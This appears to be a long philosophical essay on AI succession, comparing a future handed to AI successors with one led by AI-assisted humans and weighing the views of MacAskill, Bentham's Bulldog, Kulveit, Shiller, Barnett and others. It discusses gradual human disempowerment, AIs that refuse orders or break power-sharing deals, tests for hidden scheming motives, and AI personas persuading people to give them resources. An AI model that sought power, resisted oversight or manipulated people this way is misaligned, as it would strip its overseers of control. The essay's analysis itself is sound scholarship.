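One hope is that most people, given time and superintelligent advisers, would settle on the right moral view and act on it. The advisers could at least clear up factual disputes and mistakes in reasoning. But people who start with similar moral views can end up with very different ones if they keep developing them for long enough. Almost everyone today wants health and wealth, because these help with nearly any goal. Once technology can deliver exactly what each person wants, a life designed for bliss and a life designed to satisfy preferences will look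 less and less alike.

People may also not want to do what their wiser selves would recommend. Wealth alone doesn't seem to change this. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their fortunes could earn.

They also argue that convergence is doubtful whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't care. If there aren't, nothing leads different people to the same precise view. Even two people who decide to maximise happiness could disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of brain or computer produces them most efficiently.

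Trade between people with different values looks more promising. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar world and a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. They might also agree on projects that serve both sides, such as a society of beings who are blissful and wise. Such trades could produce a future near 100 by several standards without anyone changing their values.

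Trade works much less well between groups that each want every galaxy for their own exact purpose. They can do little better than divide the galaxies up, and if people with the right view get 5% of them, the future is worth about 5. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one person in a thousand has altruistic aims, such people will make up about one in a hundred of those who want resources without limit. Trade also fails if a handful of rulers hold all the power and none of them has the right values.

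Bargaining can make things worse. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torment them to extract concessions from someone who does. If suffering weighs more than happiness, a few threats carried out on a large scale could cancel most of the good in the future.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of a surviving future at less than 1% of what it might be. The arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and closer analysis then lowered it to between 5% and 10%. With an 80% chance of survival, this revision raises the parity bar from below 0.8 to between 4 and 8. The bar isn't firm, since it rose this much because one person thought about it for longer.

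An average of 10 can also describe very different prospects. It could mean a 10% chance of a near-best future and a 90% chance of a nearly worthless one, or that almost all futures are middling. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues against the view that most futures are either near-worthless or near-best. The parity bar is the same in both cases, but if that view were right, even a modest successor would be better than most human-led futures and far worse than a few.

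### Bentham's Bulldog's lower guesses

Bentham's Bulldog distinguishes three worlds: an optimal world, which follows the right values; a compromise world, which follows a settlement among reasonable moral views; and an unguided world, where, as in the present one, no particular set of moral values directs what happens. He expects the unguided world if humans don't hand over control. He guesses that the compromise world has below 10% of the optimal world's value, and that the unguided world has below 10% of the compromise world's. On these guesses, the unguided world is worth less than 1, and with an 80% chance of survival, H would be below 0.8.

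Bentham's Bulldog argues that people put little effort into finding out what would be best, often ignore the answer when they have one, and will lose more value this way as technology gives them more to waste. These are good reasons to think that much value will be lost, but they don't favour a figure of 10% over one of 30%, and he presents both numbers only as guesses. His estimates are also not independent of MacAskill's, since he says in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (2026) that *Better Futures* changed his mind dramatically, and he now works for Forethought.

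Much of the gap between the two estimates probably comes from whether humans could reach a compromise without handing over control. If they had a 50% chance of doing so, even the upper limits of his guesses would give h = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, which is within MacAskill's range.

### Whether the expected value is positive

All these estimates put the value of the human-led future above zero, but MacAskill and Trammell assume this for the sake of their model, and there are reasons to doubt it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering of farmed animals may already outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. A civilisation that treated digital minds the same way could cause far more suffering.

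Two people can also agree about what will happen but disagree about whether it is good overall. Suppose future people use 10% of their resources as well as possible and 2% in ways that cause suffering just as efficiently, while the rest does neither good nor harm. If suffering counts four times as heavily as happiness, this future is worth 10 − 8 = 2. If it counts ten times as heavily, the same future is worth 10 − 20 = −10. MacAskill puts the right weight between four and ten.

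He expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. Even if he is right, the bad could outweigh the good, because a missed chance adds neither good nor bad. A better reason for optimism is that hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake. Most suffering would therefore be a by-product or the result of a threat, and a rich civilisation could avoid many by-products with few of its resources. The expected value of the human-led future is probably positive, but nobody should be very confident of this. If it were negative, an AI that filled the universe with harmless paperclips would be better.

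### A narrow target for successors too

A low h lowers the parity bar. If h is 5 and humanity has an 80% chance of survival, the bar is 4, and a successor that wasted 95% of what was possible would clear it. This does not by itself show that most AIs would pass.

But the main argument for a low h is also a reason to expect little from a successor. If most of the achievable value lies in a narrow range of futures, an AI with roughly decent aims can miss that range as easily as a roughly decent humanity can. The AI would also have to decide how many beings to create and what makes their lives go well, and one bad answer could ruin the outcome even if its other answers were good.

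Compounding also magnifies small differences between humans and an AI successor. In the five-factor model, humans who average 0.5 on each factor produce a future worth about 0.03. A successor that averaged 0.4 would produce a future worth about 0.01, a third as much, while one that averaged 0.6 would produce a future worth about 0.08, two and a half times as much. An AI slightly less wise than humanity on every question could therefore produce a much less valuable future.

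Humans would have a clear advantage if careful reflection led them to converge on one view and led AIs to a different one. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this less plausible than people usually think, because the preferences that humans share are too vague to single out such a specific view. They think it more likely that almost nobody converges, in which case most humans would also fail to reach the right view, or that something draws humans, AIs and aliens alike towards it, perhaps the strength of the arguments or the felt quality of good experiences. Even then, this wouldn't change what an AI pursued if it never reflected on its aims or didn't care about the result.

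Bentham's Bulldog believes that AIs selected for virtue and philosophical skill would aim better than humans do. He may be right, but the low value of the human-led future isn't evidence that he is.

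## The alternative to succession is a humanity that also has AI

If engineers could build AIs wise enough to run the future, people could keep control and ask those AIs for advice. With that advice, they might do much better than humans have done so far. Comparing a future AI successor with humanity as it is today is therefore a mistake.

### The argument in steps

1. A successor must be able to run a civilisation, which takes AI that can plan, invent and govern at least as well as people can.
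2. To hand over control safely, people must be able to steer this AI, meaning that they can choose its aims and check that it has them.
3. People who can steer such an AI can also use it as an adviser, researcher or negotiator while keeping the final say.
4. People who refuse a handover would therefore still have the AI, so the right baseline is a humanity with the AI's help.

Suppose a company's directors want to replace the chief executive with a brilliant consultant. They could instead keep the chief executive and hire the consultant as an adviser, so they should compare the consultant with a chief executive who takes the consultant's advice.

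Some people see this alternative as the ideal. In The Trajectory's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, Daniel Faggella interviews Joe Carlsmith, who works on AI alignment and the foundations of value. In his summary, Faggella describes Carlsmith's worthy successor as a civilisation that has grown wiser and uses AI tools to help people think more clearly.

When someone compares a future AI with the human record of war and slavery, the argument justifies an adjustment for the help humans would have from AI, because nobody in that record had it. MacAskill's estimate of what a surviving humanity would achieve already allows for superintelligent advisers, so it doesn't need the adjustment.

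### What humans would gain

AI could give people better forecasts. A government, for example, could learn how a treaty was likely to fail before signing it.

AI could also give moral advice. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought's Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine each person running billions of simulated reflections, which would show what that person might conclude after millions of years of thought from different starting points. They also expect AI to help with coordination. Superintelligence could make unbreakable contracts, and AI delegates could find deals that people would never have time to look for.

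Faster medical research could give people longer and healthier lives. Someone who expected to live 500 years would have a selfish reason to care about the year 2500. But long-lived rulers might hold on to power longer.

Humans with AI could also choose successors later. If an AI would make a wonderful ruler, people who keep control now can still appoint it in fifty years, and the only loss is from the delay. If they hand over control today, they can't take it back unless the AI lets them. Keeping control therefore preserves much of what succession offers, and a handover today has to be judged against a later one by people who know more.

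Bentham's Bulldog doubts that human control is the safer starting point, because humans have sometimes locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. He suggests making an early handover reversible, through a legal process for humans to retake power. But if humans could actually use that process, they would still have the final say, and the handover would be a trial run under human control. His point about lock-in is stronger, because a dictator who never meant to give up power would prevent humanity from choosing a successor as surely as a bad AI would.

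### Kulveit's proposal to improve humanity first

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher at Charles University, makes a related proposal in an appendix to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. He accepts that some future humanity may want to hand over control. But he thinks individual humans could become much smarter and wiser, and that humanity as a whole is even further from its limits. He therefore proposes improving humanity first and deciding about a handover afterwards.

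Kulveit contrasts this with a "handover to moloch", where "moloch" is a common nickname for competition that drives everyone towards a result nobody wanted. He complains that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, and then treat it as support for the forms likely to happen by default. One can easily accept the modest claim and still reject those forms.

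The proposal is attractive because nobody has to settle now whether an AI could rule well. Its main weakness is that it has no test for when humanity has become wise enough. Without one, humanity might be too cautious ever to think itself ready, or vain enough to think so far too early. People could agree on a test in advance, for example that large majorities in most countries must still favour the handover after decades of debate.

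It can also be hard to tell whether AI is making people wiser. Kulveit warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. He notes that some personas of ChatGPT 4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, have already persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. If AI advisers are good at persuasion but bad at ethics, people might agree more and more while becoming less wise.

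### People might ignore good advice

AI advice only helps if people follow it. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people who conclude that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give most of their money to charity, rarely change how they live. He expects that if AIs told people wild animal suffering was a moral emergency, most would ignore them.

He adds that people will correct the errors they don't mind correcting, so the errors that remain will be the ones they are most attached to. He thinks that with AI advisers, past societies would have avoided some of their worst mistakes but still made many others. For example, a Roman senator might have followed an AI's advice on aqueducts and ignored it on slavery.

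In an essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill explain why even superintelligent advice might not sway people. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their goals rather than whether the goals are wrong. An ordinary person might suspect that endless reflection would lead them to stop putting their partner's interests above a stranger's, yet still buy their partner a birthday present. And an argument that would convince someone after a million years of thought may not convince them in an afternoon. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

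One reply is that good advice will become easier to follow. Many people who won't give up meat for the sake of animals would probably switch to a substitute that tasted the same and cost less. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a broader version of this reply. Most selfish wants are easier to satisfy than altruistic ones, so enormously rich people might spend most of their wealth on others even if they cared only a little about them. But Moorhouse and MacAskill don't rely on this argument, because some selfish wants have no limit, such as a wish to own galaxies as collector's items.

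It is also unclear how the handover would happen, since people who won't follow an AI's advice on wild animals seem unlikely to give it the power to act on that advice. Bentham's Bulldog answers that people already leave the future to later generations whose values will differ from their own, and that most would oppose locking in today's values. People can indeed accept a process even if they would reject some of its results. For example, a parliament that would never vote to raise interest rates may still set up an independent central bank that raises them.

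But parliaments can change the law that makes the bank independent. Humans could give AIs the same kind of revocable authority over, say, the treatment of digital minds. So the objection supports more delegation, which falls well short of succession. The objection still has some force, because people would be most tempted to revoke the AI's authority when its decisions were right but unpopular.

He also argues that a human veto would make a wise AI's decisions worse, just as a beginner's veto would make the chess champion Magnus Carlsen play worse. But Carlsen and the beginner both want to win the game, whereas a ruler may have the wrong aims. A veto also protects people against that, much as the right to refuse an operation protects patients who know no medicine.

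Even when an AI is usually right, the value of a human veto depends on how bad the AI's errors are. Suppose humans overrule an AI in 100 disputes, and the AI was right in 95. If each mistaken veto loses 1 unit of value, humans lose 95 units. If each of the AI's five errors would have destroyed 50 units, the vetoes save 250 and are worth having. If each would have destroyed only 10, the vetoes save 50 and do more harm than good.

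### Human control might not last

Humans may not be able to keep the final say. Bentham's Bulldog thinks keeping humans in charge over long periods would take a very high level of central coordination. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose control even if AI improved only gradually and no AI ever tried to seize power.

They first explain why economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. A less visible reason is that these systems need people. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Shops sell coffee to people who have money, and most people have money because someone needs their work. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and officials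 can refuse an order. Even a harmful ideology needs living believers, which has limited the damage it could do.

AI could remove this dependence one job at a time. A firm that lets AI make its decisions will outcompete one that waits for human approval, so most firms cannot afford to keep humans in charge. Workers replaced by AI lose their wages and can no longer gain anything by striking. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens productive or content, and with automated police and soldiers it has less reason to fear them. Companies can then use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation.

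Fixing one problem can make another worse. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, people come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. If it regulates AI-made culture to protect them, it also gains power over what they think. This can happen even if each AI does exactly what its owner asks, so Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AIs isn't enough to keep humans in control.

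People could grow richer but lose influence, while nearly all economic activity serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In a worse outcome, AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford to live.

Nobody has seen an economy that doesn't need human labour, so this argument relies on analogies. The most useful is with "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing their citizens, and tend to be less responsive to them. Norway is an encouraging exception. It was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive if people build them early enough. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals, offices and army, so it can't show whether those institutions would survive if human labour weren't needed.

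Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, and prediction markets in which people bet on what a policy would do if a government adopted it. They also suggest AI delegates that argue for people's interests and can keep pace with other AIs. Humanity would then be using AI to defend its own position. The risk is that people come to rely on delegates whose decisions they can't follow. They would still be in charge if they could replace a delegate that served them badly, but if they couldn't, AIs would in effect have succeeded them.

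Governments could also require human oversight, restrict what AIs may own, and tax AI revenue to pay for human participation. Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits mostly as stopgaps. A country that adopts them alone may fall behind those that don't, and companies have more reason to get around a limit the more value it sacrifices. Kulveit and colleagues don't think anyone has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

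If drift is likely, it lowers the baseline, which is a serious argument for a careful handover but not for a careless one. A careless handover could also leave people under AIs that nobody chose for their values.

The same competition would threaten a good successor. An AI that used some of its resources to be kind could fall behind AIs that put everything into growth. Bentham's Bulldog proposes tight restrictions on who may create AIs, perhaps through an international project, and rules requiring the most powerful ones to be virtuous. A world that could enforce all this would have much of the coordination it needs to keep humans in charge. It would still need somewhat more, because waiting for human approval would slow down those who complied, giving rivals a constant reason to cheat.

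Another difficulty is that some threats may develop faster than any human can react. But people can keep the final say without making every decision themselves. A car's airbag fires without the driver's input, but engineers and regulators still decide how airbags work. Humans could likewise set rules for fast AI systems and review the results, if they understood those systems well enough.

### If AI serves the wrong people, or nobody

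Being able to steer AI gives humanity better advisers, but it also makes AI more useful to bad rulers. This risk of misuse lowers the expected value of the human-led future. A handover doesn't avoid the problem, because whoever steers the successor before it takes power could give it their own aims.

If nobody can steer advanced AI, the argument for an AI-assisted humanity fails, because people couldn't trust their AI advisers. The ordinary case for a handover fails too, because people couldn't choose a successor with good aims or check that they had found one. They would have to do without such AI for as long as they could, or gamble on whatever aims it had.

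One important exception is an AI that might have good values but refuse to take orders, so that it could be a successor but never a tool. Christiano's simulated civilisation, which people would select rather than design, is an example. If people can select a good AI more easily than they can make one obey, refusing succession would mean losing the AI's help, and the baseline would fall towards a humanity without advanced AI. However, an AI that won't take orders may still be willing to give advice.

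Steering can also fail partially, and partial failures matter more for a successor than for an adviser. People have some chance of noticing and replacing an adviser with slightly wrong aims, but if a successor has the same flaw, only the successor can correct it.

### Dividing the future

Humans and AIs could also divide the future, much as people with different values might divide the galaxies. Bentham's Bulldog describes a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system and AIs direct most of the resources beyond it. Few people have plans for distant galaxies, and these would take so long to reach that people who care mainly about the near future would give up little.

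Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* compares three ways to divide resources: all to humans, all to digital minds that get far more welfare out of each unit, or 99.99% to the digital minds and 0.01% to humans. On the total view, the third division is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. From an ordinary human perspective, it may be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make civilisation so rich that even 0.01% would be a vast fortune.

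The table applies this reasoning to the solar system, with illustrative scores out of 100 on two standards. Scores on the familiar standard depend mostly on what happens to people near Earth, while the cosmic standard counts welfare equally wherever it occurs.

| Arrangement | Familiar standard | Cosmic standard |
|---|---|---|
| Humans direct everything | 100 | 10 |
| AIs direct everything | 0 | 100 |
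| A coin flip decides who directs everything | 50 | 55 |
| Humans keep the solar system and AIs direct the rest | 95 | 99 |

Compared with all-human control, the division scores 5 points lower on the familiar standard but 89 points higher on the cosmic one. Compared with all-AI control, it scores 1 point lower on the cosmic standard but 95 points higher on the familiar one. If the two scales are comparable, anyone who gives the cosmic standard a weight between about 6% and 98% should prefer the division to either kind of sole control. Someone who cares about only one standard should still prefer the division to the coin flip, so two sides that are unsure who would win a struggle both have a reason to agree to it.

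The division works less well if people care about what happens far away. Bentham's Bulldog admits that most people might be horrified if the best use of distant galaxies were to create enormous numbers of barely happy beings. He also accepts that humans could keep making serious moral errors in their own region.

The hardest problem is keeping the agreement. The digital minds would eventually outnumber humans and think much faster, and they might find a use for the solar system. For the division to hold, someone would have to be able to enforce at least these terms:

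- The AIs leave the solar system to humans, however strong they become.
- Humans don't claim the distant galaxies or build new AIs to seize them.
- Neither side creates vast suffering or threatens to.
- The terms bind the copies and descendants of everyone who accepted them.

If the AIs broke the first term and left humans with nothing, the division's value on the familiar standard would fall from 95 to 0. The division would need more than about a 53% chance of holding to beat the coin flip on that standard, since 0.53 × 95 is just over 50.

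Equal political rights could undo the agreement even without violence. Bentham's Bulldog favours giving digital minds the vote, but *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that if they became a large enough majority, they would be entitled to control taxes and property. A universal basic income could also run out quickly, because digital minds could multiply fast and live on far less than humans need. To protect humans, a constitution would have to prevent an ordinary vote from taking away their share. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether such a rule would be acceptable between groups of humans, so that it doesn't become a disguised form of racial privilege.

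They also suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the agreement and will design later generations to want this too. These minds would have to keep only one set of promises, which may be easier than having good values about everything, but they would have to keep them for as long as there were humans to protect.

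## Comparing idealised and realistic versions of both sides

Anyone comparing an AI successor with an AI-assisted humanity must decide how favourably to describe each. An idealised description assumes that a side has solved its hardest problems. It might assume that humans think carefully about ethics and act on what they learn, or that engineers build an AI exactly as wise and kind as they intended. A realistic description includes the faults a side will probably have, weighted by likelihood.

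AI succession and the human-led future each have an idealised and a realistic version, which makes four comparisons. The scores in this table are illustrative, and 100 again represents the best achievable future.

| | Realistic AI (8) | Idealised AI (90) |
|---|---|---|
| **Realistic humans (10)** | Humans lead by 2 | AI leads by 80 |
| **Idealised humans (85)** | Humans lead by 77 | AI leads by 5 |

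A comparison is informative when both sides are realistic or both are idealised. Comparing realistic humans with a realistic AI helps people decide whether to accept a successor actually on offer, while comparing the two ideals helps them decide what to work towards. The answers can differ. Here, humans are the better choice now, but AI might be the better choice eventually.

The mixed comparisons are much less useful because the winner is predictable from which side is idealised. The idealised AI leads realistic humans by 80 points, but 75 of those are the gap between idealised and realistic humans, and only 5 come from the difference between humans and AI. Likewise, 75 of the 77 points by which idealised humans lead a realistic AI come from idealising the humans.

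Both sides should meet the same standard of evidence, but one may still turn out better than the other. If engineers can inspect an AI's motives and voters can't inspect a politician's, that should count in the AI's favour in a realistic comparison.

### Shiller's argument for replacing humanity

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave its resources to artificial beings with better lives. He imagines a peaceful, voluntary extinction in which each generation is smaller than the last, or raises artificial children instead of biological ones.

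| Step in the argument | How Shiller supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness. | He assumes it, with a brief argument in a footnote. |
| 2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human vices and frailties. | He assumes it. |
| 3. Human lives are much worse than they could be. | He points to ageing, impossible desires, cruelty and prejudice. |
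| 4. People should greatly improve the lives of future generations if the cost to themselves is comparatively low, even if this changes who will exist. | He argues for it at length. |
| 5. Artificial beings could get more wellbeing out of the same resources. | He makes it a condition, and points to the land and food that humans need. |
| 6. Once people can build such beings, humanity should make way for them. | He infers it from the other five. |

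Shiller calls the fourth step the Future Beneficence Principle. He starts from the widely accepted view that it would be wrong to get rich by heating the planet, even though many of the people who suffered would owe their existence to that choice. He argues that anyone who forbids making the future worse should also favour making it better. When a choice changes who will exist, it doesn't raise or lower any particular person's wellbeing. The choice is only between a happier population and a less happy one, so a reason to avoid the worse is also a reason to choose the better. Most big policies also do both good and harm in the far future, so people who counted only the harm could hardly adopt any.

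This is a decent argument, but the principle it supports would apply just as well to a plan for making humans kinder and healthier, so it doesn't favour AI. The artificial beings come out better because, in the second and third steps, Shiller compares humans as they are with beings that he assumes could be "rational, intelligent, deeply caring, loyal, respectful, wise" and never ill.

The same assumption, that designers can build any mind they like, lets Shiller answer most objections. If someone says that overcoming our limitations makes life meaningful, he replies that designers could give artificial beings exactly the right limitations, even gambling problems if they wanted. If someone says that humans add variety, he replies that designers could create beings more varied than humans. Whatever people value in human life, he can say that designers will copy it. He finds one obvious exception,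 naturalness, which by definition nobody can build, and he thinks it would be ad hoc to make that a chief virtue.

Shiller considers whether medicine could perfect humans instead. He replies that evolution didn't make human bodies easy to repair, that genes and upbringing interact in complicated ways, and that psychology is far from curing people's emotional troubles. He concludes that building better minds from scratch will probably be easier. But he assumes that engineering will succeed while judging medicine realistically. If doctors could remove human vices as easily as engineers could leave them out of AIs, those vices would no longer count against humans.

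Shiller also replies that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space. This reply does compare idealised versions of both sides. If a perfected human and an artificial person had equally good lives, but the human used 50 times the resources, the total view would favour creating artificial people. But that is a reason for humans to give artificial people most of the resources, and humans could do that while surviving and staying in control. Shiller allows that people might keep a small number of humans for the sake of diversity.

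He is open about how much he assumes, and even says that critics may read his argument as a reductio, treating the unwelcome conclusion as a reason to reject one of the assumptions. The argument isn't evidence that engineers can build such beings. It is still interesting because, if they could, people would need a good reason to prefer their own species.

### Six conditions for a handover

Bentham's Bulldog makes his idealisation explicit. He would hand most critical decisions to AIs only after they had met six conditions. The right-hand column adds a similar condition for the humans who would otherwise stay in charge.

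| Condition | What he asks of AIs | A similar demand on humans |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that they have no hidden, scheming motives | Strong evidence that leaders don't want power for themselves |
| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in moral truth and a willingness to change their minds | Leaders and voters who look for the right answer and act on it |
| No lock-in | Values that stay open to new evidence | Institutions that later generations can revise |
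| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons | Policies that don't swing with each scandal or election |
| Intelligence | Immense cognitive superiority before they take most decisions | Enhanced minds, or superintelligent advisers whom people understand and listen to |
| Testing | Success with smaller tasks, such as running a company, and a period of joint decisions | Success in lesser offices before anyone gets great power |

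Humans who met these conditions would look for moral truth and act on it, so they would have none of the main faults that Bentham's Bulldog finds in human control. They could probably reach at least his "compromise world", instead of the far less valuable unguided world he expects. So a large part of the AI's advantage comes from assuming that only the AI reflects carefully.

The AIs might still have an edge. They would be faster, and engineers could put the same AI through ten thousand simulated crises, which nobody can do with a president. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that there is less of a limit to how compassionate or honourable an AI could be, because engineers can design AIs to be moral, while humans evolved without any such aim. This is a good reason to think the best possible AI would be better than the best possible human, but engineers may not manage to build it.

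The mismatch is clearest when he asks whether people would rather trust a very wise superintelligent AI or "a random president" with such an AI as adviser. The AI has passed every test, but nobody has screened the president. It would be fairer to compare the AI with a president who had passed the same tests, or a random president with a random AI model. He also suspects that he would prefer the decisions of Claude, Anthropic's AI, to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job. This comparison assumes away the AI's disqualifying fault but none of the presidents' faults.

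His essay's list of four possible futures has a similar problem. He says lasting human control is probably infeasible and would waste enormous value, locking in current values would be frightening, and leaving AI unguided would let values drift. He describes the future he prefers simply as one in which "careful and philosophically reflective AIs decide how the future goes". This description assumes the plan has worked, whereas the other three include what would probably go wrong.

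Bentham's Bulldog has a good reply, which is that he is recommending a target to build towards, not forecasting that people will reach it. He says his essay is mostly about whether to hand over, rather than when, and he warns that the wrong kind of handover would be terrible. In a sequel, *Can AI do philosophy?*, he says AIs aren't guaranteed to solve every philosophical question.

This is a fair defence, because people choosing a target should compare ideals. But a wiser humanity is also a possible target, and Jan Kulveit's proposal to improve humanity first aims for it. People need a reason to prefer the AI target, such as evidence that it is better than a wiser humanity or easier to reach.

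The conditions also offer some protection, because an AI that visibly fails them never gets power. The amount of protection depends on how accurate the tests are and how many of the candidates are good. Suppose 20 out of 100 candidate AIs really meet all six conditions, and the tests pass 95% of those and 10% of the others. Then 19 good AIs and 8 bad ones pass, so about 30% of those that pass are bad. If only 2 in 100 were good, about 84% of those that passed would be bad.

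Philosophical aptitude may be the hardest condition to test. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI is better than the best humans at philosophy, and designing benchmarks for philosophical ability. But people struggle to judge philosophy beyond their own level. AIs could help with this by evaluating other AIs. According to Forethought's outline of a podcast with Bentham's Bulldog, the host, Fin Moorhouse, doubts that this works well enough.

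### The paperclip maximiser and ideal humanity

People who oppose succession can make the opposite mistake. They might say that a humanity that stays in control can spend centuries working out what matters and then fill the galaxy with flourishing, while an AI would turn everything into paperclips. They are then assuming that humans will have peace, patience, wisdom and the will to act on what they learn, while the AI will have one absurd goal that it cannot question.

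The paperclip maximiser is a good answer to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent being will have good aims, because it shows that great intelligence could serve a worthless aim. But one bad AI can't show what AIs will typically be like, just as one saint can't show what humans are typically like. The human equivalent of the paperclip maximiser would be a dictator who wants statues of himself on every planet.

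A galaxy of paperclip makers might have some value. If they were conscious and enjoyed their work, their enjoyment would count on the total view, even if making paperclips is a trivial goal. People get real satisfaction from luxury watches, and an AI's wish for another paperclip may be no less worthy than a person's wish for another watch.

### Barnett's comparison and the reply to it

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett writes in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that favouring "human values" over "AI values" is largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view. In 2024 he extended this argument by comparing the AIs people are likely to build if alignment partly fails with the humans who would otherwise stay in charge. He judged that a future led by those AIs and one led by humans might be about equally good on the total view.

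On that view, whether an AI wants what humans want doesn't matter in itself. Human control is better only if it leads to more conscious beings or happier ones. Barnett doubted that it would, for several reasons.

- Unaligned AIs may well be conscious. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a very simple worm, and many theories explain it by kinds of information processing that AIs could share.
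- Humans hardly try to maximise welfare. Few of them want to fill the universe with happy beings, and they create most farm animals to eat them. In a human-led future, people would probably use most of their resources for their own consumption.
- Companies train AIs on human writing, so even unaligned AIs would probably pick up human ideas about what is valuable. Some might care about conscious experience more than humans do.
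- A human-led future could also have a small and very rich population, which may contain less welfare than a far larger number of poorer AIs.

Barnett limited this conclusion to the total view. He thought alignment was clearly valuable for anyone who cares especially about people alive today or the survival of the human species.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that Barnett was looking at the wrong resources. A mind designed to have a wonderful life could contain far more value per unit of computing power than one built to do a job. If so, the total value depends mostly on the people who set out to create good lives, even if few people do. Greenblatt expected their number to grow as humans became smarter, got better advice and reflected on what they wanted.

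He also thought that altruists could buy most of the computing power. Suppose 10% of resources belong to people who want to do as much good as possible, and the other 90% to people who compete for status. The second group might mostly want the finest land on Earth or the prettiest stars, and sell the rest cheaply.

An illustrative calculation shows how much deliberately creating good lives could matter. Each side has 100 units of resources. Ordinary consumption produces 1 point of welfare per unit, while deliberately creating good lives produces 100. Humans who devote 10 units to creating good lives get 90 + 1,000 = 1,090 points, 92% of which come from those 10 units. AIs that only consume get 100 points.

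Some of the AIs might be altruists too. Greenblatt accepted that selfishness could be equally common on both sides, in which case it would largely cancel out. But he expected thoughtful humans to end up with views closer to his own than AIs would. Even two groups that wanted good experiences could disagree about which ones were best, and he thought that one group's choice could easily be a hundred times less efficient by the other's standards. If the AIs in the example spent 10 units on lives that produced only 1 point per unit, they would still get 100.

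Barnett answered that selfish happiness counts as much as happiness someone creates for others. An AI might use its resources to give itself extremely intense pleasure. If selfish consumption produced 50 points per unit, the humans would get 4,500 + 1,000 = 5,500 points, and AIs that only consumed would get nearly as many, 5,000.

Greenblatt is probably right about humans. There are fewer than ten billion people, and someone who only wants to be happy has little use for a galaxy. He acknowledged that this is less clear for AIs, because a selfish AI might count its copies as itself and make trillions of them.

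In another reply, Rohin Shah, who also works on AI alignment, supposes that a million sets of values fit humanity's moral concepts. Humans hold a thousand of them, including yours, and give each an equal share of the future, so yours gets 1/1,000. An unaligned AI instead picks S sets at random from the million. Yours has an S in a million chance of being included, and if it is, it gets a share of 1/S. Your expected share is therefore one in a million whatever S is, a thousand times smaller than under human control.

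This model's result depends heavily on the assumption that the AI picks its values at random. If the AI instead held a thousand sets of values, half of them drawn from the thousand that humans hold, your expected share would be 0.5 × 1/1,000, or one in 2,000. Human control would then be only twice as good for you. Much therefore depends on how many human values an AI picks up from human writing, which we can't learn from the model.

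Barnett objected that future generations of humans will have new values too, and that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. Shah expected future humans to have values closer to his than unaligned AIs would, because those humans would share more of his background. Barnett compared utilitarianism to the pyramid, a shape simple enough for many unrelated civilisations to discover. Shah thought that pleasure, pain and empathy help explain why some humans become utilitarians, and that AIs may not have the same reasons.

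Barnett shows that the realistic comparison is much closer than the paperclip story suggests. Greenblatt and Shah still have the stronger argument on the total view, because we already know that some humans want what that view recommends. But Greenblatt's picture of humans who reflect deeply and trade wisely is rather optimistic. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away little, which suggests that the altruists' share may grow slowly.

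Greenblatt added that if Barnett is right that both sides would waste most of their resources, handing control to a carefully designed successor would look wonderful. That argument supports a successor much better than the AIs Barnett was describing.

### AI as a child and AI as a corporation

People can also idealise one side through the image they choose, without stating any assumptions. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that creating artificial offspring could make people's lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after everyone alive today has died. He defines them as beings that people construct with a mix of human and non-human qualities, a definition that doesn't require them to be kind or to care about anyone. But the word "offspring" makes people think of a son or daughter who learned to talk from them and will probably turn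 out well.

Paul Christiano's example of a profit-seeking automated PepsiCo is a useful corrective to the picture of AI as humanity's child. People would have made the company too, and it would outlive them, yet hardly anyone would feel a parent's pride in it. If people's opinion of succession changes when they picture the company instead of the child, their opinion depended on the picture, because those facts are the same in both cases.

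Christiano's picture of an automated company is also selective. Employees can refuse a real company's orders, customers can leave it and courts can fine it. His picture leaves out most of these restraints, just as the picture of the ideal child leaves out the risk that the child will grow up to be a tyrant. AI systems are a little like children because companies train them on human writing, and a little like firms because companies then train them to do useful work. We can't tell from either comparison which influence will matter more.

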